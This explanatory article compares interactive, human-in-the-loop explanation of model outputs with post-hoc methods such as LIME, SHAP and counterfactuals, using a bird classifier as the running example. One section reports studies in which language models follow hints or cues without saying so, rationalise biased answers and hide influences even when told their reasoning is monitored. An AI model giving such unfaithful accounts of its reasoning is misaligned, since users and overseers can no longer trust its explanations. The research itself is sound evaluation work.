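# Interactive and human-in-the-loop explanation of model outputs compared with post-hoc explanation

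## Asking, correcting and explaining: the basic distinctions

A person can make sense of a machine-learning model's output in two broad ways. One is to read an account of the finished result, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. The other is to interact with the model, which may involve responding to requests for missing information, correcting the model or getting answers to questions. Researchers call these exchanges "interactive" or "human-in-the-loop", but use both terms so loosely that two papers under the same label may study quite different things.

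### A classifier and its output

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a list of categories, such as the species of a bird in a photograph. During training, developers use photographs that people have already labelled with the species, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. During inference, also called test time, the parameters stay fixed and the model classifies a new photograph. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence, in which a model built from labelled examples classifies an unseen item presented by a user, and a further component often then generates an explanation of the classification.

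The model usually answers with a set of scores. Suppose the photograph shows a song sparrow on a twig, with leaves across its breast. The model might give 0.48 to song sparrow and 0.41 to chipping sparrow, and spread the remaining 0.11 over all the other species. The output is the label with the highest score, song sparrow, and 0.48 is the model's confidence in it. Confidence is only a number that the model computes, and a model can give a wrong answer a score of 0.95. The top two scores are close here because the leaves hide the breast, which is streaked in a song sparrow and plain grey in a chipping sparrow.

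Here x is the photograph, f is the trained model and y = f(x) is the output. Training changes f. A hint during inference (partial information about the bird, short of its name) leaves f unchanged but adds an input h, so that y = f(x, h). A post-hoc explanation is computed from f, x and y after the output exists, and changes neither f nor y. Much of the confusion over terms clears up once one asks which of these the person's involvement affects.

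### One photograph, five arrangements

Three questions sort most of the arrangements:

1. Is the output already fixed when the exchange begins?
2. Does information flow from the model to the person, or from the person to the model?
3. Can the exchange change the output?

Now put the sparrow through five cases.

In the simplest case, the model answers "song sparrow" and software then lays a heat map over the photograph to show which regions counted most towards that answer. The user may trust the answer more or less depending on whether the map highlights the bird's head or the leaves, but the answer doesn't change.

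When a different model produces scores of 0.48 and 0.41, it prompts the user to say whether the bird has a striped chest. The user, who took the photograph and saw the bird hop clear of the leaves, answers yes. The score for song sparrow rises, and the model then gives its output.

The third system is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts properties that people can name, such as "striped chest", and then computes the species from them. Suppose it wrongly marks the chest as plain and answers "chipping sparrow". The user can see this mistake and correct it, which researchers call an intervention, and the model then recomputes the species.

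The user can also hold a conversation about the answer, and what they learn depends on what they ask. They might ask why the answer was a song sparrow and not a chipping sparrow, which training photographs most resemble this one, or what would have to differ for the answer to change.

Finally, in familiarisation, the user gets no reasons. The user looks through fifty photographs, including the one of the sparrow, each with the model's answer, and notices that the answer tends to be "song sparrow" when a small brown bird sits among leaves. The user still cannot say why the model gave any one answer, but has a fair chance of guessing the next one.

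| Arrangement | Output already fixed? | Direction of information | Can the exchange change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map after the answer | Yes | Model to person | No |
| Model asks about the chest | No | Person to model | Yes |
| User corrects a detected feature | Provisionally | Both ways: the model displays its concepts, the person returns a value | Yes, the model recomputes it |
| User questions the model in conversation | Usually | Model to person, steered by the person's questions | Not by questions alone |
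| User watches fifty answers | Yes, all fifty | Model to person | No |

The entries in the conversation row are the least firm. If the user mentions along the way that the chest was striped, and the system can take that in and answer again, the remark serves as a hint and the case moves to a higher row. The heat map and the fifty answers have the same entries in every column, but a heat map concerns the computation behind one output, while the fifty answers are a record of behaviour. A user can learn from that record without access to the model's internals.

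### Interacting with a finished output

An explanation can be both interactive and post-hoc. A user can interact with it at length even when nobody is going to change the output it explains.

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, sketch what such an exchange might contain. After an initial explanation, the user could ask why the model did not predict some other class, ask for more detail, ask which training examples had the most influence, or ask for the smallest change to the input that would produce a different output. In their example, a classifier that tells dogs from fish correctly labels a picture as a fish. The user requests an explanation, worries that the background drove the answer, and asks for the influential training images. The user then erases the background and submits the edited picture. This produces a new output for a different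 input and leaves the original classification unchanged. Weld and Bansal's list of follow-up actions also includes "adjusting the model", which, unlike the others, changes f.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, distinguish interactive systems from interactive explanations. Many tools let a user click through charts or choose among explanation methods, but in these, they write, "the system is interactive but the explanation is not". An explanation is interactive in their sense only if the user can change its content. Their own system gives counterfactual statements of the form "had this attribute been different, the classification would have been different", and the user can restrict which attributes may appear. For example, a birdwatcher who is certain what the chest looks like has no use for "had the chest been plain, chipping sparrow", and could ask for a statement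 about the bill instead. Sokol and Flach warn that someone who can question a model without limit can also learn how to game it or copy it.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) divides what users do with an interactive explanation into inspecting it and correcting it. Only inspection can safely be called post-hoc. A correction changes either the present output or the model's later behaviour, and the most important thing to include in a description of a system is which of these it changes. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool that lets users refine explanations by adding and withdrawing constraints, reports that few explanation methods yet allow any interaction.

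### Interpretable by design

Researchers also distinguish between explaining an opaque model afterwards and building a model whose working parts people can read. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues call the second approach intrinsic in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024). Classic examples are linear regression and the decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a reader can follow from top to bottom. Advocates of the intrinsic approach hold that only a model designed for explanation can be explained faithfully, meaning that the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Advocates of post-hoc methods answer that opaque models can also be explained, though with difficulty, and that industry mostly uses off-the-shelf general-purpose models. Madsen and colleagues are dissatisfied with both approaches, and object in particular that many "intrinsic" models are only partly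 readable because ordinary opaque layers feed the readable component.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a model interpretable by design if its readable components are part of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. In the sparrow example, switching "striped chest" in the concept bottleneck model may change the predicted species, but repainting the heat map has no effect because the model never used it to compute the answer. Interpretability by design matters for interaction because it gives the user a component to correct.

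Inherently interpretable models were small or weak for a long time, but that has changed, at least at moderate scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Its predictions still depend partly on a remainder with no named concepts, so the objection that such models are only partly readable still applies.

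"Post-hoc" can mean after training or after the output becomes fixed. The debate over design uses the first sense. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, use the term for an explainer fitted after the decision. They put heat maps computed from the model's gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes inside the model) in a separate class, "in-hoc". The comparison with interaction needs the second sense, in which a post-hoc explanation is any account that comes after the output becomes fixed and leaves it unchanged, including gradient heat maps.

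By that definition, even a transparent model can have post-hoc explanations. Sokol and Flach built their question-and-answer system on a decision tree, and users asked their questions after the tree had classified the case. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for sorting explanation methods, states more generally that an intrinsically interpretable model "still needs its relevant result communicated".

### Two senses of "human-in-the-loop"

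"Human-in-the-loop" has two senses. In the first, a person gives the model information about the case in hand, as in the chest query and the corrected feature. In the second, a person learns how the model tends to behave from feedback on its behaviour. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the second sense. In its experiment, people guessed how a model would answer questions about fifty images and received feedback after each guess. It reports that "human-in-the-loop approaches" made the model more predictable and that explanations did not. The experiment did not test whether asking people for hints works better than showing them heat maps, because nobody gave the model hints, but a reader with the first sense in mind would take the result that way.

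Both senses differ from the most common use of the phrase in machine learning, which concerns training. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to using human input to improve a model's performance. The best-known version is active learning, which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes as alternating between acquiring labels for carefully selected examples and updating the model. An active learner may show a person our sparrow because it is uncertain about it, and ask for the species. This can look identical on the screen to a query during inference, but the reply in active learning is used to change f for later photographs, whereas a hint is used for the current photograph and leaves f unchanged.

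Corrections can be ambiguous in the same way, since a correction may apply to one case or to all later ones. Teso and colleagues discuss EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows the words behind each classification and lets the user raise or lower their weights, which affects how it sorts every later email. When a user switches "striped chest" in a concept bottleneck model, the correction applies only to that bird.

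The phrase "human in the loop" also has origins outside machine learning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person in the loop prevents harm, and to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. Both are forms of oversight, so the phrase can sound reassuring even when that is not justified. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise readers who encounter it to ask whether the person acts during training or inference and, if during inference, what effect the person has.

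Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human contributions that a process needs to produce any output from those that can redirect a process that runs by default. They would reserve "in the loop" for the first kind. By that standard, a bird classifier that waits for the user to answer a question about the bird's chest has a person in the loop. A classifier that guesses when the user doesn't answer does not, and neither does the concept bottleneck model, whose user may correct a feature or leave it alone. Most of the literature on hints and interventions ignores this restriction, but the distinction matters in practice because the option to redirect a process has no effect when users fail to notice the error.

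### Three goals

People who build these arrangements want at least three different things from them, and success at one does not bring the others along.

One goal is a more accurate output, measured by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the person's help. Hints and interventions aim at this goal, though the person giving them may learn nothing about the model. A heat map cannot improve the output, because the output is fixed before the heat map exists.

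An explanation can also aim to help a person predict the model's output. Weld and Bansal say the usual criterion is simulatability, meaning whether a user can easily predict the output for a given input. They prefer to ask whether the user can predict how a change to the input would change the output. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured two kinds of prediction, asking people whether the model would answer correctly and, separately, which answer it would give. A model doesn't have to be accurate to be predictable. For example, a classifier that calls every small brown bird a song sparrow is very easy to predict, even though it misidentifies every other species of small brown bird.

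The last goal is a better joint decision. Suppose the birdwatcher must enter a species in a survey and may follow the model or overrule it. The goal is met if the entry is correct. A birdwatcher who knows well how the model tends to behave might still accept its wrong outputs, which is called overreliance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues left for future work whether people who predict a model better also perform better when working with it.

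Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, tie the choice of measure to who decides. When the model decides and people guide it, researchers usually report accuracy and similar scores. When a person decides and the model assists, as when software warns a physician that a drug may not suit a diabetic patient, Natarajan and colleagues argue that evaluation should measure the effect on the person and on the outcome, such as the patient's health. A good score for the model is not a substitute for measuring those effects. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

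## Explanations produced after the output

Post-hoc methods differ in how much access to the model they need. Some only run the model on further inputs and compare the outputs. Others use gradients or other internal values. A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer, which requires no extra software.

### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME treats the model as a black box and imitates it near a single input, using a formula simple enough to read. It explains one score at a time, so let f(x) stand here for the score of song sparrow, 0.48. For a photograph, the software does the following:

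1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes a large number of copies, turns a random selection of patches grey in each, and runs f on every copy.
3. It gives each copy z a weight, π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original photograph and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear formula g that predicts the scores from the visible patches. Copies close to the original count most, and g may use only a few patches (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image example).

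In symbols, LIME picks the formula

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here L is the sum of π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over all the copies, z′ lists which patches are visible in copy z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If greying out the leaves lowers the score more than greying out the bird's head, the leaves get the larger coefficient, and the user learns that the model relied on the background.

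Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. For one post, LIME put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a pattern that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

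Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can express. For example, no list of patches will reveal that a model calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

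### Dividing the score among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to build a family of explanation methods called SHAP, in which the input's features are the players and the model's score is the payoff.

Take a clearer photograph with two features, the breast (A) and the head (B). Suppose the score for song sparrow is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the breast visible, 0.3 with only the head visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The credit a feature gets depends on whether it arrives first or second, so the method averages over both orders:

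| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The starting score and the two credits add up to the output: 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The two features raise the score by 0.4 and 0.2 on their own but by 0.8 together, and the method splits the extra 0.2 equally between them. A user who sees only the final credits cannot tell that 0.2 of the increase came from the combination of the features.

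With more features, the same average runs over every subset S of the set F of features, leaving out feature i:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division satisfies local accuracy and two other conditions: a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, so in practice software estimates the values. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is LIME with the copies reweighted so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

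Defining what it means to hide a feature is difficult. SHAP uses the average output over inputs that share the visible features. If song sparrows in the data mostly sit in bushes, a visible bush raises that average, and the bush can receive credit even if f does not use it. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, which removes the undeserved credit but also runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in nature.

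### Heat maps, attention and counterfactuals

*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces heat maps like the one laid over the sparrow. It applies to convolutional networks, image models whose last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. The method computes the gradient of one class's score with respect to each grid, which measures how much the score would rise if that pattern were stronger. It averages each gradient into a single weight, adds up the weighted grids, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to fit the photograph. The map is coarse because the grids are, and a short companion paper, also called *Grad-CAM* (2016), combines it with finer pixel-level maps.

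Attention maps look similar to post-hoc heatmaps, but they display weights that many language and image models compute while processing an input. These weights set how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class attention as intrinsic because the model uses these weights. They also report that several studies of whether attention explains a model's output have reached contradictory conclusions.

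A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it for people who may want to understand an automated decision about them, contest it or get a different one next time. Formally, the counterfactual is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A counterfactual explanation might be that the model would have predicted low risk if his pressure had been 110. The explanation is valid if the model does predict low risk at 110, and minimal if no smaller change would alter the prediction. If a pressure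 of 130 would have been enough, the explanation is still valid but overstates the change needed.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should not rely on post-hoc explanation in areas such as bail and medicine. The central argument goes:

1. The explanation is a second model, g, which is supposed to reproduce what the black box f does.
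2. If g matched f completely, g could replace f, and nobody would need the black box.
3. People keep f, so g must be wrong about f somewhere.
4. The user cannot tell whether the present case is one of the wrong ones, and so cannot trust the explanation or the black box behind it.

If g agrees with f 90% of the time, Rudin writes, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect.

Rudin argues that an explanation model can agree with the original model on every output and still misdescribe how it works. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, approximated the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its formula included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that used only those two could have produced similar scores. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries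 of predictions" rather than explanations. Heat maps are also incomplete, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, a picture of a dog produces almost identical maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded step 3 when they wrote that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without being the whole model. They argued that it only needs to be right near the input being explained. A formula fitted around the sparrow photograph may be accurate there even if it is useless for a photograph of a heron. This works as long as f behaves simply near x, but no linear formula will fit where f changes sharply between very similar photographs.

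A different reply to step 4 is that software can measure the error. LIME already holds the outputs of both f and g for all of its copies, so it can compare them and show the user how well this explanation fits, which is more useful than an average over all cases. But the user then has to decide how good a fit is good enough. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) found no accepted threshold in the surveys they reviewed, although fidelity was among the most widely accepted criteria.

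A measured fit between outputs doesn't answer the COMPAS objection. Running the model on altered versions of its own inputs, as LIME does, is a better answer, because an input that f never receives cannot then affect the result. ProPublica could not do this because COMPAS is proprietary. Counterfactuals found by search avoid step 1 and involve no second model, and anyone with access to f can check one by running f on x′. They are still very incomplete, since each describes a single point on the other side of the boundary.

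Rudin instead proposes using a readable model from the start. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. This seems a decisive argument for readable models when the data are tables of meaningful features, but there is no similarly short set of rules that can replace a large language model.

### Testing the reasons that language models write

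When a language model explains its own answer, it generates a second piece of text without using a second model. Nothing in how it generates that text guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for reasons can even change the answer.

Many current models write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so in order of time it is not post-hoc. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the answer was already settled before the reasoning began. For five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, they trained a simple detector to predict the model's answer from its internal activations just before the reasoning. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5.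 On questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport, 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task scored above 0.9. On logical deduction, where writing out the steps improved accuracy most, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88, so there the reasoning probably helped determine the answer. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes included a false premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

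The most common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for the stolen key to only 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen that answer before.

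These percentages depend heavily on the grader. A second grading procedure gave 82.6% on the same cases. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, where an earlier study with subtler hints had found 39%. Young also ran a keyword search, which found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. Young calls this suppression, though the final answers may omit the hint just because replies to multiple-choice questions can be short. A user who sees only the final answer usually does not learn about the hint.

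Models' reasoning may also disclose the influence of a hint more often when the hint is in the user's message than when it appears elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from sources such as emails and browsing history. Among answers that followed the preference, every model's reasoning recorded the decision to do so less often when the evidence came from the tool, and also less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their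 reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, since any short explanation leaves things out, but it has less force against a test without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was far more accurate on one version and its errors on the other followed a general bias towards "yes" or "no". The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no when asked whether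 a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked the reverse, it said the two places were too far apart to compare and again answered no. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model retrieves, but consider rationalisation more likely.

Models also do poorly at writing their own counterfactuals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues used tables small enough to run each model on every possible row, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. When they asked seven models for a counterfactual about a person's income, without further requirements, 97% of the replies were valid on average, but most changed far more than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, validity on the income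 data fell to 36%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own classifications. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that succeeded, whereas Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear relation with general ability. The results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues could check only that the edits were small, since nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked in free text. They also found that asking a model to name the key evidence first made its edits look more like human reasoning but change its answer less often.

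The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer and explain questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

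(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 80% to 86% scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. However, about 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports gains for human readers too.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in every model family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In the GPT-5 family, self-explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

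Training can make models' explanations of their answers more faithful, at least for known kinds of influence. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words or a user's opinion into questions and rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning the insertion only when it had changed their answer. The correlation between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and stayed about as high on some unfamiliar datasets. However, training on one kind of insertion did little to improve results on the other, and a deployed model will be subject to influences that its training did not cover.

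### Explaining without a person present

The largest practical advantage of post-hoc explanation over a live exchange is that nobody has to be present during inference. If a model asked one question about each of a bird survey's million photographs, and each reply took twenty seconds, the replies would take more than 5,500 hours. Software can explain all million outputs overnight if the method is fast enough. Grad-CAM needs little more than one extra pass through the network for each photograph, whereas LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues about ten minutes per image in 2016.

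A post-hoc method can also explain decisions made long ago with a model not designed to be explained. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point to court cases, where someone may have to account for a model after it has caused harm, and to banks, whose existing audits take place after a model is built. A wrong answer to a question during inference can make a model perform worse, but they say post-hoc methods cannot.

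Others can also check the explanation by producing it again. If the survey keeps the photograph, the model and the settings, an auditor can rerun LIME a year later and see whether the leaves still get the largest coefficient. An auditor can read the record of a live exchange but can't rerun it. The birdwatcher who said "yes" to the striped chest had seen the sparrow hop clear of the leaves, which the photograph doesn't show.

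## Models that ask a person questions about an image

A classifier that asks a person for help must choose which question to ask and use answers that may be wrong. In 2010, a group at Caltech and the University of California, San Diego built a system that did both for photographs of birds, and called the procedure the "visual 20 questions game". *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes an extended version. The title refers to an ignorant user, who can see that a bird has a white belly but has never heard of a pied-billed grebe, and blind software, which holds data on 200 species but often misreads the picture.

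Choosing each question based on earlier answers goes back to work by Geman and Jedynak in the 1990s. A fixed decision tree could also do this, but a tree that covered every photograph and every possible sequence of answers would be too large to prepare in advance.

### How the system chooses a question and uses the answer

Let x be the photograph, c a species and U the set of answers received so far. The system works as follows:

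1. Computer vision software gives every species a score m_c(x), and the system converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: p(c | x) = exp(κ · m_c(x)) / Σ exp(κ · m_c′(x)), where the sum runs over all species c′. The researchers fit κ on separate photographs. It controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score.
2. For each question it could ask, the system estimates how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the species, and asks the question with the largest expected reduction.
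3. When the answer u arrives, the system multiplies the probability of each species by p(u | c), the chance that a person looking at that species would give that answer. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule.
4. It returns to step 2, until the user picks a species and stops.

The chances in step 3 come from real answers, including wrong ones. Branson and colleagues used workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who answered 312 yes-or-no questions about the photographs in CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. For each question and species, the estimate is

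p(yes | c) = (β · p(yes) + n_yes) / (β + n)

Here n is the number of answers collected for that species, n_yes is the number that were "yes", and p(yes) is the share of "yes" answers across all species. The researchers set the constant β to 4, which in effect adds four imaginary answers that follow the overall average. Suppose that 20% of all answers to "Is the belly red?" are "yes", but that none of 30 workers said "yes" for the song sparrow. The estimate is then 0.8/34, or about 2%. If the estimate were zero, a single mistaken "yes" from the user would rule out the song sparrow, whatever the user answered next.

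This model of the user makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that an answer depends on the species and not on the particular photograph, which fails when leaves cover the bird's chest. Branson and colleagues show an error in which a photograph cut off part of a parakeet auklet, the user gave a wrong answer about its belly, and the system named a different bird. The second assumption is that the answers are independent once the species is given. A user who misjudges colours because the light was poor may make the same mistake about the wing, back and tail, and the system will count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

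### Two questions about four sparrows

Suppose the software has narrowed a photograph down to four species: song sparrow (0.4), chipping sparrow (0.3), field sparrow (0.2) and Lincoln's sparrow (0.1). The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

which comes to 1.85 bits here. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

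IG = H(now) − Σ p(u) · H(after answer u)

The system can ask whether the chest is striped. Song and Lincoln's sparrows have striped chests and the other two don't, so the question splits the probability evenly, but suppose people answer it wrong 20% of the time. The system can instead ask whether the bill is pink. Only the field sparrow has a pink bill, and we can suppose people always answer this question correctly.

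| | Before | "Striped" | "Not striped" | "Pink" | "Not pink" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song sparrow | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Chipping sparrow | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Field sparrow | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Lincoln's sparrow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Probability of this answer | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.41 |

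The calculation for song sparrow multiplies 0.4 by 0.8, the chance that someone looking at a song sparrow says "striped", which gives 0.32. The products for the four species add up to 0.5, and 0.32/0.5 is 0.64.

Asking about the chest leaves 1.57 bits of uncertainty on average, a reduction of 0.28. Asking about the bill leaves 1.12, a reduction of 0.72, so the system asks about the bill. If people never misjudged a striped chest, asking about the chest would reduce uncertainty by one bit and would be the better choice. A designer who ignored human error would therefore choose the wrong question here and trust the answer too much.

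Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, added requests for the user to click on a part of the bird, such as the beak. A click tells the software where that part is, and so roughly where to look for the others. Clicks took 3.0 seconds on average and questions about features took 7.6, so the number of questions was no longer a fair measure of effort. Wah and colleagues instead divided the expected gain from each request by its expected answering time and chose the request with the highest result. If the question about the bill takes ten seconds and the one about the chest takes three, they yield 0.07 and 0.09 bits per second, so the system now asks about the chest first. In simulations with both clicks and questions, selecting by gain per second cut the average time to identify a bird from 94.0 to 58.4 seconds.

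Both rules look only one question ahead, so they can miss a pair of questions that would be more useful together than either is alone. Later systems use the same calculation to choose which concept label to request in a concept bottleneck model, or to build whole classifiers from chains of questions, a method called information pursuit.

### Tests with stored answers

The computer scientist James Hays summarises the 2010 version's results in lecture slides (Hays, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*). The vision software alone identified 19% of the birds, users' answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. Adding the software to users' answers improved accuracy only slightly, but it reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. Hays asks whether that reduction is really significant.

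By 2014 the software had improved enough to identify about 55% of the birds by itself. Branson and colleagues tested the new version by simulation. They had already collected an answer from Mechanical Turk for every question about every photograph, so when the system asked a question, they looked up the stored answer and the time it had taken. The simulated user stopped as soon as the correct species was at the top of the list.

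| Version | Average seconds per bird |
|---|---|
| Highest gain per second, no computer vision | 76.66 |
| Random questions, with computer vision | 42.27 |
| Highest information gain, with computer vision | 32.52 |
| Highest gain per second, with computer vision | 20.53 |

Computer vision saved more time than any rule for choosing questions. Much of the saving must come from the roughly 55% of bird photographs for which the software's first guess was right, because the simulated user then stopped at once, without answering any questions, and the time was recorded as zero seconds. If the other 45% account for all of the time, they took an average of about 46 seconds each.

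Computer vision also changes which questions are most useful. For one photograph, the system with computer vision asked whether the throat was white and then named the right species. Without computer vision, it started with a less relevant question and still had the species wrong after sixty questions. The average time was 27.59 seconds with only yes-or-no questions, and multiple-choice questions reduced it to 23.06 seconds. Clicks account for the rest of the improvement. The system usually asked for a click at the start or not at all, probably because one click is enough to correct the worst mistakes about where the bird is.

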